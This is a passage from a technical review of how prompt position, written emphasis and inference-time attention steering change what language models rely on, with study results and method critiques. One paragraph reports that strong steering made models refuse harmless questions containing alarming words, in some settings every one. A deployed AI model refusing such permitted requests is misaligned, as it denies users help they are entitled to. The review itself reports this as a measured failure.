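Three of the four new models did almost equally well with the problem in both positions in a long prompt of solved problems. An older model, MiMo-v2-Flash, lost 88 points in the same test and got only 8% right. When the problem came at the end, all four new models scored between 94% and 100%, so tens of thousands of tokens of irrelevant mathematics did little harm there.

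The large drops among unsolved problems are harder to interpret, because a model may not be able to tell which problem to answer when the intended one is in the middle of many others. In the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% at the end. Such errors may have more to do with picking the wrong problem than with difficulty using information in the middle of a text.

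Position also matters less in short lists. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list and whether models followed it.

### Where the pattern could come from

The causal mask, which stops a token from using later ones, gives early tokens an advantage that grows with each layer. Suppose a prompt has three tokens and every attention head divides its weight equally among the tokens it may use. After one layer, the last token's vector contains an equal share of information from each token. In the second layer, the last token again takes a third of its information from each vector, but all three vectors now contain information from the first token, and only one contains information from the last.

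| Share of the last token's information | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer of attention | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Two layers of attention | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Two layers, each keeping half of the old vector | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The last row is closer to a real transformer, which adds the output of attention to the running vector instead of replacing it. The last token keeps much of its own information, the mask still gives the first token an advantage, and the tokens in the middle have the least influence.

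Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that in a simplified model with attention alone, the first token's share approaches 100% as layers are added. Position encoding, the method by which a model takes account of word order, can pull the other way. One version subtracts m times the distance between two tokens from their attention score. A single layer then favours the nearest tokens, but over t layers the greatest influence comes from a token about

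**t / (eᵐ − 1)**

positions back. With m = 0.1 and 32 layers, that is about 300 tokens. A larger m favours recent text, and more layers favour earlier text. Rotary encoding, which Qwen models use, turns queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, and its preference for nearby tokens is much weaker.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, extended the attention-only theory to include the part of the vector that each layer keeps. They estimated the size of that part in ten real models and predicted how much each position influences the next word. Their average error was 0.09, compared with 0.62 for the theory with attention alone, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match with measured influence) to 1 (the worst possible). The main tests used passages of only 256 tokens, and the researchers didn't test whether low influence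 in the middle leads to wrong answers.

Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, argues that the pattern exists before a model has had any training. Training evidently matters too, because when Wu and colleagues trained very small models to retrieve one of eight labels, the dip in the middle appeared only when the answers in the training data were at the two ends. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), which shares its title with the 2023 finding, attributes the dip to training on a mixture of tasks, some needing old information and others recent information. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) reports that more training on long texts made the dip much smaller in one model, Hunyuan-A13B.

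These explanations are compatible. The design may put the middle of the prompt at a disadvantage that training can increase or reduce, which would also explain why models with the same basic design differ so much.

### Several mentions of one person

Position can also determine which mention of a person a model relies on. A biography may show that its subject is a woman through her first name, the word "actress" and several pronouns, any of which is enough to predict the next "she". In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) compared BERT and GPT-2 on Wikipedia biographies with two to six such cues. Unlike GPT-2, BERT fills in a missing word using the text on both sides.

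They made a second version of each biography with every gender cue reversed, so "Ron Masak is an American actor" became "Amy Willinsky is an American actress". They then copied the value vector of one cue from the changed version into the original and measured how much the probability of the correct pronoun fell.

BERT relied most on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Replacing names with "he" or "she" didn't change which cues contributed most to the models' internal vectors, so a preference for names or pronouns doesn't fully explain the difference. When there were only two cues, however, GPT-2 relied more on the first, probably because they were a first name and a surname, and a surname rarely indicates gender.

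Despite this result, GPT-2 may still use the earlier mentions, because by the later layers the vector at the last "he" may already contain information from "Ron" and "actor". Swapping that vector for its changed counterpart would then replace the information from all three cues at once, whereas changing the vector at "Ron" can't affect the information that comes from a later "he". BERT and GPT-2 also differ in their training, and both are small models from before 2020, so the experiment doesn't show which mention would most influence a current chat model.

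## Emphasis written into the prompt

A user can write a name in capitals, put a passage in quotation marks, repeat a question or say that the answer is very important. These changes might raise accuracy and might also make the model rely on different cues.

Emphasis can raise accuracy without increasing the model's reliance on the emphasised words, or the reverse. Quotation marks could raise accuracy just by showing where a passage ends, and capitals could increase reliance on a word that shouldn't affect the answer. Accuracy is easy to measure, but measuring the change in reliance takes two name swaps, one in the plain prompt and one in the emphasised prompt. Suppose replacing Porsche with BMW shifts the log odds of "Stuttgart" by 6 in the plain prompt and by 8 when the employer's name is in capitals. The capitals have then increased the model's reliance on the employer. Most experiments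 on written emphasis don't make this comparison, so they are better evidence about accuracy than about reliance on cues.

### Marking the question or the passage

*It Is Not About What You Say* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) tested nine open models on questions paired with passages to answer them from. The questions came from three reading datasets: Natural Questions (Google searches), SQuAD (questions paid workers wrote about Wikipedia articles) and AdversarialQA (questions earlier models got wrong). The researchers put the question, the passage or both inside asterisks, quotation marks, "mark" tags or "emphasize" tags. They also varied whether the question or the passage came first.

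Their main results cover Llama 2 7B, GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2. With no markers, putting the passage first raised average accuracy from 36.44% to 49.90%. The table compares this with the averages for marked prompts, calculated from the full results for all four markers.

| Part marked | Question first | Passage first |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.4% | 49.9% |
| Question | 34.3% | 49.3% |
| Passage | 47.4% | 51.9% |
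| Both | 47.5% | 51.4% |

Shaier and colleagues concluded that emphasising the passage works better on average than emphasising the question, but the benefit depends heavily on which comes first. Marking the passage added 11 points when the question came first and only 2 when the passage did. Moving the passage to the front without any markers helped more, on average, than adding any of the markers to a question-first prompt.

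The conclusion doesn't hold for Llama 2, the largest of the four models, when the passage comes first. On SQuAD, emphasize tags around the passage raised its accuracy from 60.4% to 72.2% with the question first, but lowered it from 72.9% to 70.4% with the passage first. With the passage still first, tags around the question raised accuracy to 78.1%, and tags around both parts raised it to 81.5%.

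How the prompts end may explain much of this. The question-first prompts end with the last sentence of the passage, and nothing shows that an answer should follow. Models such as GPT-2 were trained only to continue text, so they may continue the passage instead of answering. A closing tag or quotation mark shows that the passage is over. The passage-first prompts end with the question, which already invites an answer, so a marker helps less there. This would also explain why marking both parts worked about as well as marking the passage alone, even though hardly anything stands out when nearly the whole prompt is marked. If so, the markers helped by separating the passage from the question rather than by emphasising either one.

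Shaier and colleagues averaged the attention weights on the marked text in the two GPT-2 models and found no clear link with accuracy. In the smaller model, a passage in quotation marks received more than twice as much attention per token as a passage in asterisks (0.0094 against 0.0041), but accuracy was lower with quotation marks (41.2% against 44.9%).

### Known and unknown answers

Shaier and colleagues also split the questions by whether each model could answer them without the passage. With the passage first, they compared the plain prompt with their best marked version. These are Llama 2's results:

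| Dataset | Unknown, plain | Unknown, marked | Known, plain | Known, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 46.4% | 49.9% | 93.4% | 93.6% |
| SQuAD | 70.0% | 79.7% | 88.6% | 91.9% |
| AdversarialQA | 42.7% | 51.9% | 77.9% | 71.7% |

Across the four models and three datasets, marking raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points on unknown answers and 0.9 on known ones. The larger gain could mean that markers make models rely more on the passage, where they have to find unknown answers, but accuracy on known answers was also already high and had less room to rise. The known groups were small in the GPT-2 models, which could answer only 2% to 12% of the questions unaided. A passage that contradicts what the model knows would better test which source it used.

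The scoring adds more doubt. An answer counted as right if the reference answer appeared in the model's output. By this rule, Llama 2 got 58.1% of Natural Questions right, but the researchers read 100 of its answers and judged 82% correct. That gap is larger than most of the effects in the study. A marker could therefore raise the score by making the model copy the passage's exact wording, without making more of its answers correct.

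All nine models date from 2023 or earlier and have at most 13 billion parameters. The two trained to follow instructions gave less consistent results. In MPT-7B Instruct, putting the passage first lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 25.0% to 13.0%. In Falcon-7B Instruct, with the passage first, marking the question lowered accuracy from 39.8% to between 12.6% and 20.8%, depending on the marker.

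### Capital letters

In *Attention is Case-Sensitive*, Dillitzer, Sohn and colleagues (2026) took questions from three benchmarks, located the correct answer in each prompt and changed only the case of the letters. Some versions had the answer in capitals and the rest in lower case, while others had the answer in alternating case, like "StUtTgArT".

In Qwen2.5 7B, putting the answer in capitals amid lower-case text raised its share of attention by 2.05 percentage points and accuracy by 1.85 points. Alternating case drew more attention, an extra 2.75 points, but accuracy fell by up to 2.88 points when the answer was in alternating case. The other text models without written reasoning showed the same pattern, sometimes much more strongly. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, capitals raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 29.59% to 44.39%, while alternating case lowered it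 by as much as 13.96 points.

Accuracy rose because the capitals revealed the answer. In a multiple-choice question, only the right option was in capitals, so a model could choose the option that looked different without knowing anything about the subject. Dillitzer and colleagues chose this design to study the effect of letter case without having to guess which words matter. But a user who doesn't know the answer can't capitalise it, so the gains are weak evidence of what capitals would do in ordinary use.

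The experiment is better evidence that models use capitals as a cue, though it doesn't show whether the capitals led the model to read the option more carefully or simply to pick it. Capitalising one wrong option would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the 15 versions did that. The closest test put the right answer in lower case and everything else in alternating case, which lowered Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro by 6.84 points. Alternating case also makes the rest of the question harder to read, so this drop has more than one possible cause.

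Changing the case affects the model's internal vectors as well as its attention. Dillitzer and colleagues compared late-layer vectors with those for normally written text, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity averaged 0.496 with the answer in capitals and 0.341 with it in alternating case. "StUtTgArT" probably breaks into tokens that rarely appeared together in training, so the model may attend to the word and still get less information from it.

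In another test, Dillitzer and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 7B 500 neutral sentences and asked which single word in each had received its "primary focus". The model named the word they had chosen in advance 12.6% of the time when the sentence was written normally, 93.0% when that word was in capitals and the rest in lower case, and 76.8% when that word was in alternating case. They treat the answers as reports of the model's attention, but the capitals are visible in the prompt, so the model could pick out the odd word without any access to its own attention weights.

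Two text-only reasoning models barely responded to letter case. The largest rise in attention was 0.23 points in Qwen3 4B Thinking and 0.07 in GPT-OSS 20B, and accuracy mostly stayed within half a point of its normal level. Dillitzer and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning filters out the effect of letter case. That could explain the stable accuracy, but not the small changes in attention, because they measured attention before the model wrote its first token. The models' training or the format of their prompts may explain why attention changed so little.

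### Repeating the whole prompt

Markers and capitals leave the words in the same order, so they don't change which tokens can use which others. The causal mask stops tokens from using later ones, so the vectors of whichever comes first, the question or the passage, can't contain information from the other. Since this limit applies in both orders, the mask alone doesn't explain why passage-first prompts did better in Shaier and colleagues' tests.

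Ok and Lee (2026) point out in *Lost in the Prompt Order* that when multiple-choice options come before the passage, the model computes the options' vectors without any of the evidence. Those vectors therefore can't hold information about which option the passage supports.

Writing the whole prompt twice gets around this limit. The vectors in the first copy stay the same, but every token in the second copy can attend to all of the first. In a repeated Porsche prompt, the second "Anna Keller" can attend to "Porsche", while the first could not. Repeating the whole prompt isn't strictly emphasis, because no part stands out more than before.

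Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested the method on seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. They used seven benchmarks and ran the three multiple-choice ones in two orders, which gave 70 comparisons. When the models were told not to reason, repetition was significantly better in 47 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition made no difference, chance would produce only three or four wins and about as many losses.

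The researchers designed two of the benchmarks to show the method's usefulness. In one, the model sees a list of 50 names and has to give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21.33% to 97.33%. When the model first reads the list, it has no information about which position the question will ask for, but in the second copy each name's vector can incorporate the question and the whole list. The two custom tasks account for 14 of the 70 comparisons, so at least 33 of the 47 wins came from the 56 comparisons on standard benchmarks.

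The list of names is a rare case in which accuracy also shows which words the model relied on. Stored knowledge can't help, and a random choice from the list would be right only 2% of the time, so a model that answers correctly nearly every time must be using the name in the right position. A higher score on a general knowledge test doesn't show which words the model used.

Two other results support the explanation based on the causal mask. Padding the prompt with full stops to the length of the repeated version didn't improve performance, so extra length alone doesn't explain the gain. Repetition also helped more when the options came before the question than when they came after it. But Leviathan and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal values, so this evidence is indirect.

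### Repetition and reasoning

When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in only 5 of 28 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. They suggest that written reasoning often starts by repeating parts of the prompt, so the model already has a second copy of those parts.

In *Echoes as Anchors*, Hao, Li and colleagues also found that reasoning models tend to restate the question at the start of their reasoning. They trained models to do this before working out an answer, and also prompted models to return to the question partway through. They report consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks.

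*Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured copying on mathematics problems set in long prompts. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% and 43.7% of the three-word sequences in the reasoning also appeared in the prompt, depending on the model. Some overlap is unavoidable because a model has to mention the quantities in a problem. But with prompts of about 64,000 tokens, 52.7% of the ten-word sequences in Qwen3.5 9B's reasoning were copies, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The paper treats copying on this scale as a fault that training should correct. Restating a short question may have quite different effects from copying much of a long prompt.

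### Repeating selected words

Repeating everything is expensive for long prompts. The number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the prompt's length, so a second copy roughly quadruples the computation for attention. Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, therefore repeat only the tokens that the model finds hardest to predict. The score for a token is

**−log p(token | all earlier tokens)**

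which is high when the token is surprising. In the Porsche prompt, "Porsche" would probably score highly, because thousands of employers could follow "works for". A small added network estimates the scores partway through the layers. The chosen tokens then go at the end of the prompt, after the line "Pay attention to these key tokens". Unlike full repetition, this makes part of the prompt stand out.

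Repeating 15% of the tokens multiplies the attention computation by about 1.15², or 1.32, not counting the computation needed to choose which tokens to repeat. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5 3B.

| Benchmark | No repetition | Whole prompt repeated | 15% of tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 84.2% | 87.3% | 85.5% |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 47.5% | 51.0% | 50.3% |
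| General knowledge (MMLU) | 62.5% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Harder general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 27.8% | 27.3% | 27.8% |
| Average of seven benchmarks | 66.9% | 68.5% | 68.3% |

Full repetition helped on average but not in every case. It lowered the MMLU score of Google's Gemma 4 E4B from 74.0% to 72.9%. In a test of long prompts, Qwen2.5 3B gained 2.3 points from full repetition at 8,000 tokens and nothing at 16,000. By contrast, in Leviathan and colleagues' tests without reasoning, full repetition never did significantly worse than the unrepeated prompt.

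Repeating random or easily predicted tokens helped much less, so the gain doesn't come merely from the instruction to pay attention or from a longer prompt. Fragments of words were also less useful than whole words. On a set of science questions, Llama 3.2 3B scored 61.5% when the method repeated only the selected tokens, 64.6% when it repeated the whole words containing them, and 66.0% when it added a neighbouring word on each side. Widjaja and colleagues measured accuracy, but did not swap the repeated words to test whether the model relied on them more.

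Evidence on repeating just the question is mixed. According to Leviathan and colleagues, *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, 2024) found no gains from this in reading tasks, while a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues found that telling a model to read the question again improved its reasoning. In the tests of knowledge conflicts, a second copy of a false sentence made Pythia models more likely to give the false answer.

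Repeating a word more times doesn't always have more effect. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, started prompts with up to 30 copies of one word and measured the probability of that word coming next. When the prediction came immediately after the copies, the probability rose with the number of copies and then levelled off. When a new sentence came between the copies and the prediction, the probability usually rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5 14B, it fell from an average of 0.223 after 3 copies to 0.065 after 30.

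Wang reports the later fall in all 13 models, using this measure for each word:

**(highest probability − probability after 30 copies) / highest probability**

The measure can't be negative, because 30 copies is one of the counts used to find the highest probability. Random variation would therefore produce a positive average even if the true curve never fell. The average curves are better evidence of a fall, and they peaked before 30 copies in 12 of the 13 models. Some of the falls were small, such as the drop in average probability from 0.039 to 0.033 in OLMo 2 1B.

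Wang also looked at attention in several of the models. In those that predict the next word, total attention to the repeated block grew with the number of copies, while each copy received less. The word could therefore become less likely as an answer even as its copies together received more of the attention. Few real prompts look like this, but the result suggests that repeating a word for emphasis may not keep increasing its influence.

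### Emotional and urgent wording

People also stress a whole request by showing how they feel about it. Earlier studies had reported that emotional prompts can improve performance. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, tested this by adding a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six benchmarks, without changing the questions' facts or difficulty. The added sentence usually had little effect on the accuracy of Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2. Accuracy was especially stable on school mathematics and medical questions, and varied more on questions about social situations.

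Stronger emotional wording made little further difference. On medical questions, the researchers compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. To check whether the main results depended on GPT-4o's sentences, they also tested emotional sentences written by four graduate students. The results followed the same pattern, but this check used only one model and 219 questions, too few to detect small effects.

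These sentences expressed the user's feelings rather than a deadline or the importance of a particular fact, so they are only indirect evidence about urgent requests. They are even weaker evidence about remarks like "the employer's name is important".

The added sentences apparently helped on some questions and hurt on others, and these changes largely cancelled out in the average. When Zhao and colleagues trained a small network to choose one of the six emotions for each question, the gains were more reliable than with the same emotion throughout.

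## Changing attention inside the model

Capital letters, markers and repetition all change the tokens a model receives, so a different answer could come from the new tokens rather than from extra attention. In attention steering, researchers leave the prompt unchanged and adjust the attention weights while the model runs to give a chosen span of text a larger share of the attention. The wording can't explain any change in the answer, so steering directly tests whether giving a span more attention makes the model use it.

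### Four ways to shift attention

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Your Model Where to Attend*, introduced PASTA, which shrinks the attention to everything outside the span. In selected heads, it multiplies the weight of each outside token by a small number α, usually 0.01, then rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1:

**new share of span = old share / (old share + α × (1 − old share))**

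SpotLight starts from a target share. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, check the span's current share in every head. If it is below the target, they add a bias to the span's attention scores before softmax:

**bias = log(target share / current share)**

Guardieiro and colleagues use a simpler rule in their method, InstABoost. They add the same bias B to the span's scores in every head and layer, whatever its current share. This multiplies the span's weights by eᴮ before rescaling:

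**new share of span = eᴮ × old share / (eᴮ × old share + 1 − old share)**

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* that adding to the attention scores and multiplying the attention weights are mathematically equivalent. Adding a bias to a span's scores raises the log odds of its share of attention by exactly that bias. Shrinking the weights on everything else to a hundredth has the same effect as a bias of 4.61.

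Suppose a head gives the span a weight of 0.1. PASTA reduces the remaining 0.9 to 0.009, so the span's share becomes 0.1/0.109, or 0.92. A fivefold boost with InstABoost (a bias of 1.61) raises the span's weight to 0.5, so its share becomes 0.5/1.4, or 0.36. With a target of 0.3, SpotLight adds a bias of log(0.3/0.1), or 1.10. This triples the span's weight to 0.3, but the total is now 1.2, so the share is only 0.25. Reaching 0.3 would require a bias of about 1.35.

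The methods differ even more in a head that hardly attends to the span:

| Method | Share if it was 0.1 | Share if it was 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| PASTA, everything else × 0.01 | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| InstABoost, span × 5 | 0.36 | 0.005 |

SpotLight gives the span nearly the same share of attention in both heads, even though the second may serve a quite different function. InstABoost leaves the second head almost unchanged. PASTA would change it a lot, but only if it is one of the selected heads.

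SEKA changes the keys instead of the weights. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, edit the key vector k of each highlighted token before the model computes any attention scores. In its simplest form, the edit is

**new key = k + gPk**

The matrix P picks out the part of the key that lies in certain directions. The edit multiplies that part by 1 + g, where g sets the strength of the edit, and leaves the rest unchanged. The full method combines two such edits.

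Li and colleagues used 100 synthetic examples to find the directions. In one, a sentence says that a portfolio manager allocates capital across equities and bonds. They put either a relevant question or one about a climate model before the sentence, so that it could affect the keys, then compared the keys at "capital". An adaptive version, AdaSEKA, learns four sets of directions from different datasets and mixes them to suit each prompt.

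SEKA's effect on the score of a span with a weight of 0.1 depends on the query. The score rises if the query points the same way as the enlarged part of the key and falls if it points the opposite way.

### Choosing the heads

To choose which attention heads PASTA steers, Zhang and colleagues steer one head at a time on 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks, rank the heads by the results, and keep those that rank highly on every task. They recommend steering 50 to 150 heads, out of 1,024 in Llama 7B. When they steered every head, the model did worse on a formatting task than it did without steering.

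Venkateswaran and Contractor found the opposite with SpotLight. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering all heads worked best, while steering a single layer, or one head in one layer, often did worse than no steering. Steering strength may explain the disagreement. PASTA multiplies the span's relative weight by 100, whereas the SpotLight experiments used a target share of only 0.1.

SEKA steers the heads whose keys change most between relevant and irrelevant questions. These heads are mainly in the middle and later layers. Choosing them takes one or two minutes, compared with about two hours for PASTA's search.

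### Following instructions

Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on two older models, Llama 7B and GPT-J, using four tasks. In two tasks, they emphasised an instruction, either to give a person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format, or to change "he" and "she" to "they". In the third, the model had to name an occupation stated at the start of a biography, and they emphasised the biography's first sentence. In the fourth, they emphasised a new fact that the model had to accept in place of an old one. The table shows Llama 7B's scores in percent.

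| Task | Plain prompt | Asterisks | Three solved examples | PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | PASTA, this task included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid JSON | 60.0 | 18.6 | 84.9 | 88.2 | 96.6 |
| Pronouns changed | 71.8 | 39.1 | 59.1 | 83.7 | 96.4 |
| Occupation | 87.4 | 90.6 | 88.8 | 93.5 | 95.3 |
| New fact preferred | 58.5 | 57.7 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 99.6 |

PASTA beat every kind of prompt in the table, but the JSON score measures only the format. When PASTA steered attention heads chosen on other tasks, the share of answers that also gave the right occupation fell from 54.9% to 49.1%. Rewording the instruction without any steering raised GPT-J's share of answers in valid JSON from 28.8% to 63.3%, and its share with changed pronouns from 39.9% to 76.0%.

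Li and colleagues note that the pronoun score is flawed too, because it gives full marks to an empty answer, which contains no unchanged pronouns. They used a corrected score that also checks whether the rest of the text is still there. On this score, Qwen3 4B got 93.1 without steering, 47.2 with PASTA's original head search, and 95.8 with a different choice of heads.

Venkateswaran and Contractor tested SpotLight on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. One benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. For all seven models, SpotLight increased the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 42% without steering, 44% with PASTA and 51% with SpotLight. In Qwen2.5 72B, the figures were 49%, 52% and 55%.

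When the instructions appeared only at the start of a five-turn conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% without steering and 9.3% with SpotLight. Repeating the instructions at every turn reduced the drop to about 5% without steering. Venkateswaran and Contractor still report higher accuracy with SpotLight than with repetition, and further gains from combining the two.

Guardieiro and colleagues compared three steering methods with an ordinary instruction in Llama 3 8B. The table shows the percentage of successful answers on four groups of tasks.

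| Task | No instruction | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expressing an emotion | 4.3 | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Playing a character who seeks power or wealth | 16.0 | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Continuing a text without toxic language | 5.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |
| Answering factual questions | 59.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |

On the last two groups, the plain instruction did as well as InstABoost and at least as well as the other methods. The differences on toxic language are within the margin of error. For some of the factual questions, the instruction only asked for the correct answer, and extra attention to that request can't supply a fact the model lacks. Steering helped most with emotions, where the instruction specifies what the answer should be like.

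*Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a steering method that changes which tokens to emphasise as the model's reasoning develops. The method outperformed a version without steering on every benchmark in the comparison. It was also more effective than steering towards the original question throughout.

### Conflicting facts

Steering has its largest effects on CounterFact, the test behind the last row of PASTA's table. In a typical prompt, Kevin Garnett was previously a professional basketball player but is currently a professional baseball player, and the model has to give his profession. Garnett really played basketball, so both the prompt and the model's stored knowledge support the old answer. The score is the share of cases in which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.

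Li and colleagues repeated this test and two others on newer models. The table shows some of their results. The PASTA figures are the best from three ways of choosing heads, and the pronoun scores use the corrected measure.

| Model and task | Plain prompt | Asterisks | PASTA | SEKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, new fact preferred | 37.6 | 45.5 | 76.8 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3 14B, occupation | 85.2 | 90.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 |
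| Qwen3 14B, pronouns | 98.4 | 98.9 | 91.0 | 98.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B, new fact preferred | 55.0 | 57.6 | 78.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B, occupation | 89.9 | 91.0 | 82.6 | 92.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pronouns | 41.3 | 38.9 | 67.4 | 81.5 |

In Qwen3 14B, asterisks did slightly better than SEKA on occupations and pronouns, although AdaSEKA did slightly better than both. On conflicting facts, asterisks helped only a little, while SEKA led the model to prefer the new fact almost every time.

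This is good evidence that steering increases reliance on the highlighted sentence, because the two facts lead to different answers. But the highlight also marks the fact the researchers want the model to use. The occupation test has the same weakness, since the highlighted sentence states the occupation. SpotLight's test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining two facts from ten paragraphs, has it too. Highlighting those two facts raised Llama 3.1 8B's exact answers from 54% to 59%, but a user who could pick them out would have little need to ask the question. Instructions are a fairer test because users know which part of a prompt is the instruction.

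SEKA's results support steering in general more strongly than they support its learned directions. On conflicting facts, Qwen3 4B scored 45.0 with no steering, 95.0 with random directions and 99.0 with learned ones, so most of the gain didn't depend on finding directions that mark relevant text. In Gemma 3 12B, however, random directions raised the score only from 45.3 to 63.1, while learned ones raised it to 98.9.

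Some of the best settings for Gemma 3 12B used a negative g, which shrinks or reverses the part of the key that is supposed to signal relevance. This could still increase attention if the query pointed the other way, but then the directions would not be working as intended. Li and colleagues show the resulting attention only for one example in a different model, so it isn't clear what happened to attention in Gemma.

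### Passages in the middle of a prompt

Li and colleagues also tested whether steering could help models find information in the middle of a long prompt. They gave Qwen3 models 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position. Highlighting roughly passages 5 to 25 with SEKA raised accuracy in the middle so much that the usual dip became a peak. Weaker steering of about 41 to 48 of Qwen3 8B's 288 key-value heads made accuracy more even across positions, with little loss at the beginning and end.

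This highlight revealed much less about where the answer was than the one in CounterFact, because it covered about two-thirds of the passages. The result therefore supports the idea that models miss information in the middle partly because they give it too little attention. Highlighting all 30 passages mostly helped at the beginning and end, and could slightly worsen the drop in accuracy in the middle. PASTA generally made the model less accurate than it was without steering, whether it highlighted the middle passages or all of them.

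### Too much steering

Because attention weights add up to 1, extra attention to one span leaves less for the rest of the prompt. If the span starts at 0.1, the rest falls from 0.9 to 0.64 after a fivefold boost, 0.32 after a nineteenfold boost and 0.08 after a hundredfold boost. Guardieiro and colleagues proved for a simplified model that a strong enough boost stops it from using other facts it needs.

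When PASTA emphasised the JSON instruction, 91.5% of GPT-J's answers were valid JSON, but only 18.6% gave the right occupation. That figure was 25.1% without steering and 72.7% with three solved examples. Emphasising the instruction apparently made the model use the biography less.

Guardieiro and colleagues saw a similar failure with SpotLight when they told Llama 3 8B to sound sad and asked how it defined art. The model answered the question sadly with a target of 0.2, but with a target of 0.4 it described its sadness and never mentioned art. With InstABoost, the model still gave a relevant answer at a nineteenfold boost. The difference may arise because SpotLight makes much larger changes than InstABoost to heads that normally ignore the instruction.

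Over-steering can also make a model too cautious. Venkateswaran and Contractor gave models a list of harmful topics to refuse, then asked them both harmful questions and harmless ones that contained alarming words, such as how to "blow up" on social media. With a higher target, models refused more of the harmful questions but also more of the harmless ones. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless question. Extreme settings of SpotLight made the models' output incoherent.

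The right strength is hard to know in advance. Venkateswaran and Contractor found that IFEval scores changed little with the target share. But *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026), which had to rebuild SpotLight from its description, reports that a target of 0.3 made performance significantly worse, so it used 0.1.

### Speed and memory

Modern software, such as the widely used FlashAttention, computes attention in small blocks and never stores the full table of weights. PASTA needs the full table, so it can't use this method. SEKA can, because it finishes its edits before the attention step. Li and colleagues measured the overhead for Qwen3 8B on prompts averaging 4,362 tokens. Their memory figures are for ten prompts at once.

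| Method | Seconds per prompt | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 | 27.6 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 | 50.8 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 | 27.7 GB |
| AdaSEKA | 0.82 | 43.2 GB |

*PRISM-Δ* (2026), which presents a newer highlighting method, also describes SEKA's overhead as close to zero. SpotLight increased response times by 3% to 33% in Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests on two models. Their baseline lacked the usual optimisations, so the slowdown could be larger in a fast commercial system.

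### What a changed answer proves

Steering shows that attention to a span can change an answer, which a map of attention weights can't establish. It doesn't show that the model ignored the span before steering. Llama 7B already preferred the new fact in 58.5% of the CounterFact prompts without steering, so in many of them the sentence stating that fact may already have been influencing the answer.

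Even when the unsteered model gives the old answer, it may be using the new fact. Suppose the new fact adds 2 to the log odds of "baseball", while the old fact and stored knowledge together subtract 3. The total is −1, so the model answers "basketball". If steering doubles the new fact's contribution to 4, the total becomes +1 and the answer changes to "baseball". But the model was already using the new fact before steering, because deleting it from the prompt would have lowered the log odds from −1 to −3.

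Successful steering also doesn't prove that too little attention caused the original error, since a larger value vector can make up for a small attention weight. Zeng and colleagues use this in V-Steer, which enlarges the value vectors of one instruction and shrinks those of a conflicting one. If the span in the worked example has a weight of 0.1, multiplying its value vectors by 5 makes it contribute as much to the head's output as it would with a weight of 0.5, but the other tokens keep their combined weight of 0.9.

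V-Steer was tested on prompts in which the system and user instructions conflicted, for example by asking for answers in different languages. In one set of prompts, Llama 3.1 70B followed the system instruction 4.9% of the time. Adding the sentence "You must always follow this constraint" raised this to 31.7%, and V-Steer raised it to 92.0%. V-Steer also weakened the user's instruction, so the gain doesn't come only from strengthening the system instruction.

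As with written emphasis, a better test of reliance would compare the effect of a name swap with and without steering. Most of these experiments instead measure task success, and they highlight text that should help with the task.

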